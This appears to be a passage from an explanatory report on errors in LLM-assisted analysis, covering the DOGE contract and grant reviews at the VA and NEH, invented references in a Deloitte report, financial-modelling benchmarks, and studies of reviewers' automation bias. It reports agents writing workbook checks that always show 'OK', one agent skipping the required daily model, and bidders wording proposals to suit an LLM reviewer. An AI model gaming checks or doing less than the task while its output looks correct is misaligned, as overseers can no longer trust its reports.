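| Contracts terminated or being terminated, July 2025 list | 1,667 | 366, of which the VA later reinstated 17 |

Bureaucracy Times reports that the inspector general attributed the error of more than $100 billion to an ordinary dashboard for tracking the terminations, which miscalculated their values, and to officials who compiled the lists without knowing contracting terms. Lavingia's program had also inflated the value of contracts, but it is not part of the reported explanation.

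The VA could have caught this error too by comparing two of its own numbers. In March it valued all its contracts at more than $67 billion, but in May it told Congress that it had cancelled $120.8 billion of them. The two totals may not measure quite the same thing, since one could cover a year's spending and the other the whole life of each contract, but the difference was still a good reason to ask how they were calculated.

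The July count was wrong for a different reason. About 1,300 of the 1,667 contracts had ended normally, including orders for wheelchair ramps, prosthetics and surgical implants. One official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". The total would have been wrong even if every row had been a real contract with the right end date, because "ended" and "terminated" mean different things. The inspector general's own figures need similar care. *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026) reports that 1,775 of the 2,210 contract actions in the review were reinstated or never terminated. Reviewers didn't necessarily save all 1,775, because the VA may never have seriously considered cancelling many of them.

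Contracting staff generally followed the rules when terminating contracts. Of the 267 terminated contracts that reached a settlement, 150 cost the government nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million. Officials said the terminations had "no negative impact". That is hard to reconcile with the loss of support for cancer research, although nobody has documented harm to a patient from terminating a contract that the LLM flagged. The clearest documented harm from the inflated figures is that Congress lacked an accurate list for about a year. The VA sent a corrected list in April 2026, which the inspector general did not audit.

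### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

DOGE staff used an LLM more directly at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, authors and grant holders sued, and the case revealed the spreadsheets and emails behind the decision and produced sworn testimony about it. McMahon (2026), the federal judge, reconstructs the process in detail in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

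NEH staff made the first list after Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. They rated grants made since January 2021 as "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable" for their connection with DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". In March they passed the spreadsheet to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, who had no experience of government, grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

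Fox then gave ChatGPT the short spreadsheet description of each grant that NEH staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. The court cites 1,162 rows of the resulting sheet.

ChatGPT's labels depended on the wording of this question, which had two serious faults. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" also set the lowest possible threshold, so that a passing mention of culture or identity could be enough. McMahon gives four examples of projects that ChatGPT classified as DEI:

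| Project | Reason for the label |
|---|---|
| Recovering damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses | The description mentioned insight into "Jewish thought" |
| How the plastics industry changed American building codes | ChatGPT said the industry had influenced city officials, and added "#DEI" |
| China's persecution of the Uyghurs | Apparently, it concerned an ethnic and religious group |
| American women in Paris from the 1890s to 1968 | Apparently, it concerned women |

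The answer about plastics is plainly wrong. The other three are harder to blame on ChatGPT, because research on women or a persecuted minority does relate to diversity in some way, and Fox had asked whether it related at all. McMahon mentions ChatGPT's "hallucinatory propensities", but a more accurate model could have given much the same answers. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", so a question as broad as Fox's was bound to flag many of the projects the agency exists to fund.

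### Who checked the list

NEH staff knew the grants and had already marked these ones in the spreadsheet as unrelated to the president's orders, which provided a good check on ChatGPT's labels. When ChatGPT answered yes, somebody could have settled the disagreement by reading the application. But a disagreement counted as a success, because the purpose of this stage, Fox testified, was to "isolate" more grants to terminate.

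Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read any applications. Cavanaugh said they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained, and called the description "thorough". Outside experts, agency staff and a national council would normally have reviewed each proposal before the NEH awarded these grants.

The revised list went back to the NEH's leaders, so the people responsible for the grants saw it, but accounts differ on how much choice they had. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes the acting chair, Michael McDonald, as cancelling the grants based on information from subordinates. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, quotes an email to DOGE, apparently from McDonald, that said "it's your decision" whether to stop funding the projects. McMahon concluded that DOGE officials had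 exercised decisive authority over which grants to terminate. If that is right, the final human approval was a formality, because McDonald didn't believe he could refuse.

It is also unclear how much ChatGPT changed the outcome, because many of the grants might have been ended whatever it answered. On 12 March, the day of DOGE's first meeting with NEH leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet of 1,295 grants made under President Biden, with about $322 million still unspent. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". Adam Wolfson, the agency's current acting chair, recalled Fox and Cavanaugh saying they wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not they involved DEI.

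News reports differ on how ChatGPT was used. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* describes it as a tool for identifying grants to terminate, while CBS News describes it as a way to come up with rationales. If ChatGPT selected the grants, better definitions and checking a sample of its answers could have reduced the mistakes. If it only supplied reasons for a decision that people had already made, checking its answers would have improved the reasons without changing which grants were cancelled. Fox's testimony gives some support to both accounts, because he was looking for additional grants to terminate but also used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI.

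### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial, on the basis of undisputed evidence. She gave three grounds:

- The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.
- They violated the guarantee of equal protection in the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the federal government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.
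- They were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers, because no statute gave DOGE the authority to choose and terminate NEH grants.

The plaintiffs had also argued that the government acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one. This argument is the closest to a complaint about bad analysis, but it isn't among the three grounds in McMahon's opening summary. None of those grounds depends on ChatGPT having made mistakes, so even an accurate list of projects about women or Jewish history would have had the same legal problem. McMahon wrote that DOGE "blatantly used protected characteristics as criteria for grant termination", in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

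McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, but for some grant holders the year they had planned was already over. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the trade in antiquities. According to the complaint, the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. Her grant period would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow, lost a whole fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the NEH. The harm is much better documented than in the VA case, because the people who lost money knew it and could sue the government.

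### Comparing bids

The VA and the NEH were reviewing contracts and grants they had already awarded. When a public body uses an LLM to score new bids, the scores can affect who wins.

Suppose a council puts its cleaning contract out to tender, with 40 points for price and 60 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 40 points for price, and the others lose points in proportion. If contractor A bids £23.33 an hour and contractor B bids £24.00, A gets 40 points and B gets 38.9. An LLM then scores the written proposals for quality. If it gives B two more points than A, B wins the contract.

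Two marks is a small difference for a judgement about prose. LLMs have given different answers to the same question in tests of data analysis, so their marks for a bid may well vary by this much, although those tests didn't involve real tenders. The council could check by having the LLM mark the same two bids ten times, with the order reversed in half of the runs. If the winner changes, the council shouldn't use the marks to decide the contract. A consistent winner wouldn't prove the marks right, because the LLM could be rewarding the wrong thing every time.

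Prices are easier to check, but bidders lay out their costs differently. One may quote for a year and another for a month, or one may include cleaning materials and the other charge extra for them. An LLM that combines both bids in one table has to put the figures on the same basis, and the finished table won't show whether it did. The council can avoid most of the problem by giving every bidder the same template, with the units and the period already filled in.

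Bidders can also tailor their wording to an LLM reviewer. Lavingia published a version of his program online in late March 2025, and later heard from VA contractors who wanted to make sure they kept their contracts. Anyone who read the code could see that the LLM received only the first 10,000 characters and that it was supposed to spare "direct patient care". A cleaning company could have put that phrase on the first page of its next contract. There is no evidence that any contractor did this, but public buyers usually publish their tender criteria, so bidders can match their wording to them without seeing any code. This can mislead a human evaluator too, but a human is more likely to ask for proof that the company did the work it describes.

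The financial documents in a bid warrant the same suspicion. A supplier can ask an LLM for a cash-flow forecast or a cost breakdown, and the buyer receives any mistakes without seeing the request or the calculations behind them. Suppose contractor A's LLM left one of the four sites out of the total for staff costs. The bid would look cheap, and the council might discover the mistake only when A asked for more money or stopped cleaning the site. The council can ask for a workbook with live formulas instead of a PDF, and compare past income and costs with the company's published accounts. A second LLM that reads only the bid can check whether the figures add up, but not whether they are true.

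### Reports that governments buy

Governments also pay consultants for analysis, and consultants use LLMs to help write it. In the best-known case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

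Deloitte corrected the report in October 2025 and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, it disclosed that the work had involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. Later that year, journalists found references to non-existent research in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador for about C$1.6 million.

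In the Australian case, both Deloitte's own review and the department's acceptance of the report should have caught the invented references. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two and needs no special skill, so probably nobody at either organisation looked them all up. Rudge caught the problem because he knew the field well enough to find some of the titles odd. The documented harm is modest. The department got a partial refund and an embarrassing correction, and there is no evidence that any jobseeker lost money because of the invented references.

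Invented references have also appeared in contract disputes. In September 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from companies that lose federal tenders, dismissed a complaint from Oready because the firm had repeatedly cited decisions that didn't exist. The office caught the false citations easily because it keeps records of its own decisions.

Invented references are different from errors of data analysis, though both are often called hallucinations. Anyone can confirm that a reference is invented by searching for the book or judgment. A search would not expose the council's figure of £22.50 an hour for contractor B, because the mistake is in the averaging. According to the disclosure in Deloitte's case, GPT-4o helped to assess whether the system's computer code matched its legal and business requirements, which is data analysis. Correcting the references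 did not test that work.

An invented reference in a report suggests that an LLM wrote at least part of the text and that nobody checked the source before the report went out. An official who finds one should ask for the data and calculations behind the main figures before relying on any of them.

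## Finance: models, forecasts and reports

A financial model is a workbook that estimates what a company, a loan or a deal will be worth under a set of assumptions. A private equity firm considering buying a company might build one around three connected statements, which cover what the company earns and spends, what it owns and owes, and how cash moves in and out. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the analyst's managers change the assumptions, for example by cutting growth from 5% to 2%, to see whether the purchase still makes sense. The model then goes to the client, whose own analysts do the same.

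This only works if the cells depend on one another. The growth rate is in one cell on an assumptions sheet. Revenue on the next sheet refers to that cell, profit refers to revenue, and the valuation refers to profit. Some models are circular, because a company's value depends on the return its investors require, and a common way of estimating that return uses the company's value. The modeller must guess a value and recalculate until the guess and the result agree. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of guessing that a company's equity is worth $60 million, getting an answer of $80 million and reporting that figure without putting it back into the calculation.

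### A price rise counted twice

Suppose contractor A, the council's cheaper cleaning firm, wants a bank loan, and its owner is also thinking of selling. The firm expects to earn £210,000 from the council next year, including a 5% price rise. An LLM building the financial model mistakes this figure for the current year's revenue and adds the 5% again.

| Sheet | Calculation | Correct | Price rise added twice |
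|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Next year's income | £210,000 | £220,500 |
| Costs | Wages and materials | £168,000 | £168,000 |
| Profit | Revenue − costs | £42,000 | £52,500 |
| Valuation | Profit ÷ (10% − 2%) | £525,000 | £656,250 |
| Loan | Profit ÷ yearly payments of £38,000 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

The valuation uses a standard formula that assumes profit grows at a steady rate forever. It divides next year's profit by the return a buyer wants (10%) minus the growth rate (2%). For the loan, the bank wants profit to be at least 1.25 times the yearly payments.

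Revenue is only 5% too high, but the costs haven't changed, so profit and the valuation are 25% too high. A buyer could overpay by £131,250 and then publish the inflated value in its own accounts. The bank would approve a loan that should fail the bank's own test. Every formula is correct, and the sheets agree because they all start from the same wrong revenue.

The valuation is also sensitive to assumptions that nobody can look up. Raising the assumed growth rate from 2% to 3% increases the valuation from £525,000 to £600,000, with no change in next year's profit.

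### Most of the cells right, most of the workbooks wrong

*SpreadsheetBench 2* tests how well LLMs handle workbooks of this kind. Finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours building complete workbooks from company filings and financial reports, then removed parts of them or inserted errors. The 321 tasks average 11.8 sheets and 594 cells to change. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models:

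| Type of task | Target cells correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Completing a financial model | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.4% | 12.0% |
| Making charts | Not measured | 62.5% |
| All | 77.2% | 34.9% |

The target cells are the ones the model had to change. Apart from the charts, a task counted as correct only if every cell in the workbook was right, including those the model should have left alone. The financial modelling tasks averaged 1,165 target cells. If each cell independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, only 31% of workbooks would be perfect, and at 89.7% almost none would be. A third were perfect, so the errors must cluster, as one would expect when a single wrong cell feeds many others.

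Checking a few cells is therefore an unreliable way to verify a workbook. The perfect workbooks had all their target cells right, so the failed financial models must have averaged about 84%. In a workbook that is 84% right, a check of five random target cells has a 43% chance of finding no errors. If only one cell in 1,165 is wrong, five checks will miss it more than 99% of the time. Checking inputs is even less likely to reveal an error, because the language model only had to leave them unchanged.

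Exact matching may have rejected some workbooks that were correct in a different way, but many failures were real. The most common causes were that Opus hadn't inspected the workbook enough or had chosen the wrong cells to change. In one banking workbook, it wrote formulas from general financial knowledge, such as dividing total equity by the number of shares. The calculations were correct in principle, but the formulas referred to the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the target cells were right.

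The error-fixing tasks most resemble a reviewer's work, because the instructions didn't give the location or type of the errors. Opus fixed 87% of the cells affected by a wrong plus or minus sign, but only 45% of those affected by mixed units and 40% of those affected by double counting. It fixed 27% of those affected by averaging over the wrong range, the mistake that left five countries out of Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. GPT-5.2 did better on averages and double counting but fixed only 20% of the sign errors. The hardest errors to fix were visible ones, such as a cell displaying #REF!. No model fixed more than 23% of these, probably because the cause is often on another sheet. These results are a reason to worry about having one LLM check another's workbook.

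*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues) lists results only for the original eight models, all dated March 2026. Newer models would probably do considerably better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came third on SpreadsheetBench 2, scored 52.6% on a similar test, Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), while Claude Fable 5.1 led that test in October 2026 with 76.7%.

### Building a model from scratch

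Vals AI gives agents a business scenario and source files for a financial model that would take an expert at least five hours to build. Agents do each task twice, once by filling in a template and once from an empty workbook. When Claude Fable 5.1 started from an empty workbook, it passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the number checks. A formula passes if it refers to the right cells, but its result is still wrong if one of those cells contains an error, as happened in contractor A's valuation.

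Nearly all the models did worst on valuing leveraged buyouts (purchases funded mostly by debt) and on discounted cash flow valuations, which add up a company's future cash after marking down the later years. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% on both, compared with 87% on summaries of company data. Vals AI says errors spread through these valuations because each is one long chain of calculations, while errors in a summary stay where they are. This explanation seems right, though buyouts also require more financial knowledge.

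An imperfect draft could still be worth having, because Claude Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and cost about $16 per task. Whether a firm saves money depends on how long someone spends checking the draft, which the test doesn't measure.

For MBABench, Yen and colleagues took 202 tasks from financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one, an LLM agent has to model the purchase of a fictional company called Macrohard and calculate the return over ten years. Another LLM marked each workbook for accuracy, formulas and format. It agreed with human experts on 92% of a sample of 408 judgements.

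Agents built on Claude Fable 5 did best overall, followed closely by those built on GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores fell as the tasks got harder. The best agent scored 92.4 out of 100 on tasks that need little financial expertise, but the best score was 72.6 on tasks too hard for a recent graduate to do without help. The scores include credit for formatting, such as fonts and borders, so a score of 72.6 doesn't mean that 72.6% of the figures were right.

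Some of the errors wouldn't have shown up in the answer. One agent had to add up four quarters of a company's results, and its formula was off by one quarter. The quarters were so similar that the total still came out as expected. Anyone who checked the total against the known answer would have approved the formula, which could then give a wrong total when the company had an unusual quarter.

The follow-up, MBABench-2.0, is much stricter. It has 101 new tasks, the hardest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and break only a few of up to 125 other rules, such as not typing numbers directly into formulas. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16% of the tasks. Poeltl and colleagues did not test human modellers, so it isn't clear how many people would pass.

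On the figures alone, the top agent got 59% of the medium and harder tasks completely right, and 45% of the hardest group. Poeltl and colleagues looked at every attempt with a wrong figure and identified the main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
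| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Recording a tax payment as money coming in |
| Missing a sense check | 2% | Letting a product's share of customers grow past 100% |

The first two causes explained 85% of the failures by Claude and GPT agents, but only 52% of the failures by weaker agents. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in scientific data analysis. Testing the formulas won't reveal a misreading, such as the price rise that the LLM counted twice. A reviewer can find it only by comparing the financial model with what contractor A said about its revenue.

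In one task, an agent must model a company's finances on each of 3,653 days and then answer 130 questions. If the agent forgets to deduct a $100 expense from cash on one day, the cash balance is wrong on every later day. Only one agent, Anthropic's Claude Cowork running Fable 5.1, answered all 130 questions correctly. On one question, seven agents gave a balance of 933.6 million instead of the cash movement, which was 26.4 million. Kimi K3 avoided most of the work by building a monthly model instead of a daily one.

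Agents often put checks into their workbooks, but some of these are almost useless. GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it fell between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, one cell was supposed to show "OK" if all the checks had passed. It counted only the cells that displayed "FAIL", so it still showed "OK" when a check returned an error such as #VALUE!. Poeltl and colleagues found this problem in dozens of workbooks. A manager who sees "OK" at the top of a model should ask what would make that cell report a failure.

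The choice of product also matters, mostly because it affects how easily people can review the result. The same LLM got about the same share of figures right in different commercial products, but its pass rate varied widely. The Excel add-ins often left out sources for the assumptions and notes explaining the formulas, which reviewers need.

### What happens when an assumption changes

A financial model has to keep working when managers change its assumptions. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 131 tasks: 82 changes to existing workbooks, 39 questions about a workbook and 10 new workbooks. When a task produces a workbook, an LLM marks it against criteria that experts have reviewed, 3,225 in all. On the 120 tasks kept private, the two best of the five language models tested were GPT-5.5, which scored 49.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 49.2%.

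For some criteria, the marker changes an input and recalculates the workbook, for example raising an interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5% to check whether the interest bill changes to the right amount. When editing existing workbooks, the five models met between 49% and 68% of the criteria for correct formulas, but only 15% to 37% of the criteria tested by changing an input.

One reason is that LLMs sometimes type a number where a formula should be. Suppose the LLM typed £52,500 as contractor A's profit instead of subtracting costs from revenue. An official at the bank notices the extra price rise and corrects revenue to £210,000. The profit stays at £52,500 and the valuation at £656,250, so the loan still passes when it should not.

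Kundurthy and colleagues also describe four recurring numerical mistakes: adding a payment that should be subtracted, shifting dates by a year, entering 5% as 5.0 instead of 0.05, and discounting from the wrong end of a period. The date and discounting mistakes are the most likely to go unnoticed, because the result still looks reasonable.

The editing tasks varied widely in difficulty. The five models averaged below 30% on 17 of the 75 private tasks and didn't reach 70% on any of the 75. Even GPT-5.5 answered only half of the questions about workbooks correctly. Many of these questions required it to change an assumption and recalculate, which is more demanding than the lookups that Ravnik and colleagues set on fund reports. These models are from the first half of 2026, and later ones have improved on similar work.

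Most of these tests use files that experts prepared for them. *Finch* (2025) uses material from real offices, including spreadsheets and emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its 172 workflows cover 1,710 spreadsheets, along with PDFs and images. Of these workflows, 119 include calculation and 44 involve entering or importing data, sometimes from a PDF or a picture. An accounts office has to enter its data before anyone can build a model, and checking the model's formulas will not catch an error made while copying an invoice.

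A finance team that produces the same report each month also needs consistent answers. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports a test in which models attempted each of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents five times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 54% of the questions right on all five attempts.

### Why there are few public cases

The best-known spreadsheet losses in finance are older than LLMs. Kundurthy and colleagues mention a formula error that contributed to JPMorgan's "London Whale" trading loss of more than $6 billion, and errors that led the mortgage company Fannie Mae to restate its accounts by $1.1 billion in 2003. Poeltl and colleagues mention Barclays, which bought 179 more of Lehman Brothers' assets than it meant to in 2008 because a spreadsheet was unclear. Both papers introduce their tests with mistakes made by people, although a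 loss caused by an LLM would have been a better example.

Public evidence that LLM analysis has caused a loss or a restatement at a bank, fund or listed company seems thin, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens. A firm that catches a wrong figure before sending it out has no reason to tell anyone, and a firm that has already sent one to a client may settle the matter privately. Listed companies have to correct errors in their published accounts that are large enough to matter to investors, but they need not disclose what software produced the figure. They may not know, since a formula written by an LLM looks the same as one written by an analyst.

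Some errors may never come to light. A buyer who pays £656,250 for contractor A will see a first-year profit of £42,000 instead of £52,500. The buyer may blame rising wages or a bad year, and nobody will go back to the revenue sheet. By contrast, journalists, an inspector general and a court exposed the VA and NEH cases. Bank supervisors can examine the models a bank relies on, but they usually keep their findings confidential.

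Surveys by software vendors and consultancies don't fill the gap, because they depend on what managers have noticed and are willing to admit, and the companies that run them often sell a remedy. A finance team could learn more by recording which of its figures came from an LLM, how often reviewers changed them, and by how much.

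## Why human reviewers miss the errors

Suppose the LLM has averaged the site rates, and an official has to approve a briefing that puts contractor B at £22.50 an hour. To catch the mistake, the official needs everything in this table:

| What the reviewer needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|
| A reason to doubt the figure | £22.50 looks as plausible as the correct £24.00 |
| The source data | The briefing gives the rate but not the workbook |
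| A way to reconstruct the calculation | Nothing shows whether the rate is a plain average or total cost divided by total hours |
| Time | VA officials had less than 11 hours to deal with 1,049 contract actions |
| The authority to reject it | The NEH's acting chair apparently told DOGE that the decision on grants was theirs |

If each of these five were in place 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be in place only 33% of the time. They aren't independent, because an official who sees nothing odd about £22.50 won't open the workbook even if somebody has attached it.

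### Twenty-two analysts check an AI's work

Gu and colleagues gave reviewers nearly everything they needed to check an AI's analysis. The 22 participants all analysed data at a large software company, in jobs ranging from programme manager to data scientist. Each reviewed between one and four analyses by ChatGPT, drawn from a set of ten. Eight of the ten contained a mistake that ChatGPT had actually made. Participants could see ChatGPT's explanation, its code, the original data and a table for each intermediate step. The researchers also explained the goal of each analysis and began with a practice task that contained an error, to keep people alert.

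Participants mainly either checked the procedure or inspected the data. To check the procedure, they read the explanation and the code and asked whether the steps made sense. To inspect the data, they filtered the tables, looked for odd values and asked whether the result was believable. In 41 of the 52 reviews, people started with the procedure. They often turned to the data once something looked wrong.

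A reviewer who follows the procedure can still adopt the AI's reasoning. One participant checked a count of returned items in which the AI had counted units instead of distinct products. The participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then approved the result because it matched.

Inspecting the data can mislead people too. In another task, the AI calculated percentages from the wrong totals. A finance manager said that percentages adding up to 100% would be reassuring at a glance, and did not notice the error. But percentages of the wrong totals also add up to 100%, down the columns instead of across the rows or vice versa.

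Gu and colleagues list the steps each participant took. In 11 of the 39 reviews of a faulty analysis (28%), the list doesn't include noticing a problem. Sorting these reviews by the type of mistake gives a clear pattern:

| The AI's mistake | Reviews | No problem noticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the data | 14 | 1 | Left "Nivea Men" out of a list of Nivea products |
| Misread the question | 10 | 5 | Counted units instead of products |
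| Calculated wrongly | 10 | 4 | Divided by the wrong totals |
| Calculated wrongly and misread the data | 5 | 1 | Counted bookings as flights |

The numbers are small, and some people who noticed a problem may not have found the right one. But the pattern makes sense. Anyone who scrolls through the products can see that some are missing, but a count of units looks as ordinary as a count of products, so it is harder to notice when one is mistaken for the other. The council's averaging mistake is hard to notice for the same reason.

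Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions, such as how it interpreted a column called "2021". Not knowing Python did not always prevent participants from checking the AI's work. One person with no Python experience translated the steps into SQL to check them.

### Finding errors in spreadsheets, alone and in groups

Experiments on human-built spreadsheets are older and larger. Panko reviews nine, in which more than 1,000 participants found 60% of the errors on average. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and in the experiments that *Thinking is Bad* (2008) describes, they examined every formula. A silent error in a spreadsheet is like a typing error that produces a different real word, such as "live" for "love". In its comparison with proofreading, the same paper reports that readers catch only about 70% of these typing errors, but about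 85% to 95% of those that produce a non-word, such as "ther".

Detection rates for individual errors vary widely around the average. In one experiment that Panko reports, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. The seven hardest were each found by fewer than 40% of the developers, and three were each missed by more than 90%. Nobody found all 14. Panko also warns that people are especially bad at noticing omissions, which is worrying because agents in the GDP.xlsx test gave lists in which every entry was correct but several entries were missing.

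Experience with spreadsheets doesn't seem to help reviewers much. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which participants found 56% of the errors. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones but did no better.

Groups find more errors than people working alone. In a 1999 experiment by Panko, groups of three found 83% of the errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of students who had worked alone into every possible group of three, and calculated that these groups would have found 81%. This suggests that groups do better because they combine what each member has already found, and that discussion adds little.

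However, each additional reviewer finds fewer new errors. If three people each found 60% of the errors, and their misses were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The actual results were more than ten percentage points lower, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Having three officials review the council's briefing would add little if all three thought £22.50 looked reasonable.

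In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) points out that earlier researchers hadn't matched the planted errors to the types and frequency of real ones. The detection rate in an office could therefore be higher or lower than 60%.

### When the figure comes from an AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to checking an LLM's work on a spreadsheet. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures from tables in company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's, and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers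 imitated mistakes that LLMs had made in earlier work.

People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for which emissions to count, although these rules were at the bottom of every screen. In one table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's correct figure, because seeing why it was right required specialist knowledge.

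Like Gu and colleagues' analysts, people in this experiment were better at comparing values than at judging whether a value was the right kind. The results don't prove automation bias, because nobody did the task without the AI's figures and the rules may simply have been difficult. The better evidence of bias is that people with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. People also rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct value, which suggests that some were avoiding the extra work. They rejected fewer correct figures too, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

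In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning problems. They programmed the chatbot to give some correct answers and some confident wrong ones. Compared with people working alone, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time (Futurism, *Just Giving Up*).

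Other experiments have found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the AI's advice led the experts to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (about 7%) and to correct a wrong one 29 times.

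The 7% and the 80% measure different things. The 7% is a share of all the medical experts' assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. Shaw and Nave's 80% covers only cases where the chatbot was wrong and the person had chosen to ask it. The medical experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while Shaw and Nave used a severe test, puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer.

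People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an image identification task. When people could see the right answer for themselves, both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. One group followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the other at 3.9%.

Professionals doing their own work may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was weaker when experts did realistic tasks than when paid online participants judged subjects they had no stake in. But expertise doesn't reliably protect people. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, cites an experiment in which management consultants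 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right with an AI than without it, on a task the researchers chose because the AI handled it badly.

### Warnings, explanations and pay

General warnings don't seem to help reviewers find errors much. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave marketing and sales professionals an LLM's analyses of marketing data, with plain-language explanations. They told participants repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes, and asked them to find some. Participants still often missed serious flaws, many of which required no technical knowledge to recognise. Dividing the analysis into clear steps and listing alternatives to each choice helped, but participants often struggled to reason through the steps and alternatives.

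Warnings about particular mistakes look more promising. *MUSE* (2026) tests a tool for supervising data-science agents. In its user study, participants succeeded 90% of the time with two versions of the tool and 50% of the time with a third, which didn't flag possible mistakes, though the versions may have differed in other ways too. Participants tended to act on warnings that came with a fix, but not on those that required knowledge of the subject. That is a serious limitation, because 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes were unverified assumptions about how the data was organised.

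Evidence may be more useful to reviewers than explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants cared most about the evidence behind the AI's answer, whether or not they also had an explanation. They looked at sources far more when the evidence was beside the answer than when they had only a link. The council's official would probably be more likely to check the hours if they were next to the £22.50.

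Confidence scores can make the problem worse. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people, who became more confident in their own answers after seeing an LLM's, especially when the LLM's answer came with a confidence score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that giving people arguments for both sides made them more accurate when the LLM was wrong, but found no evidence that it improved their accuracy overall.

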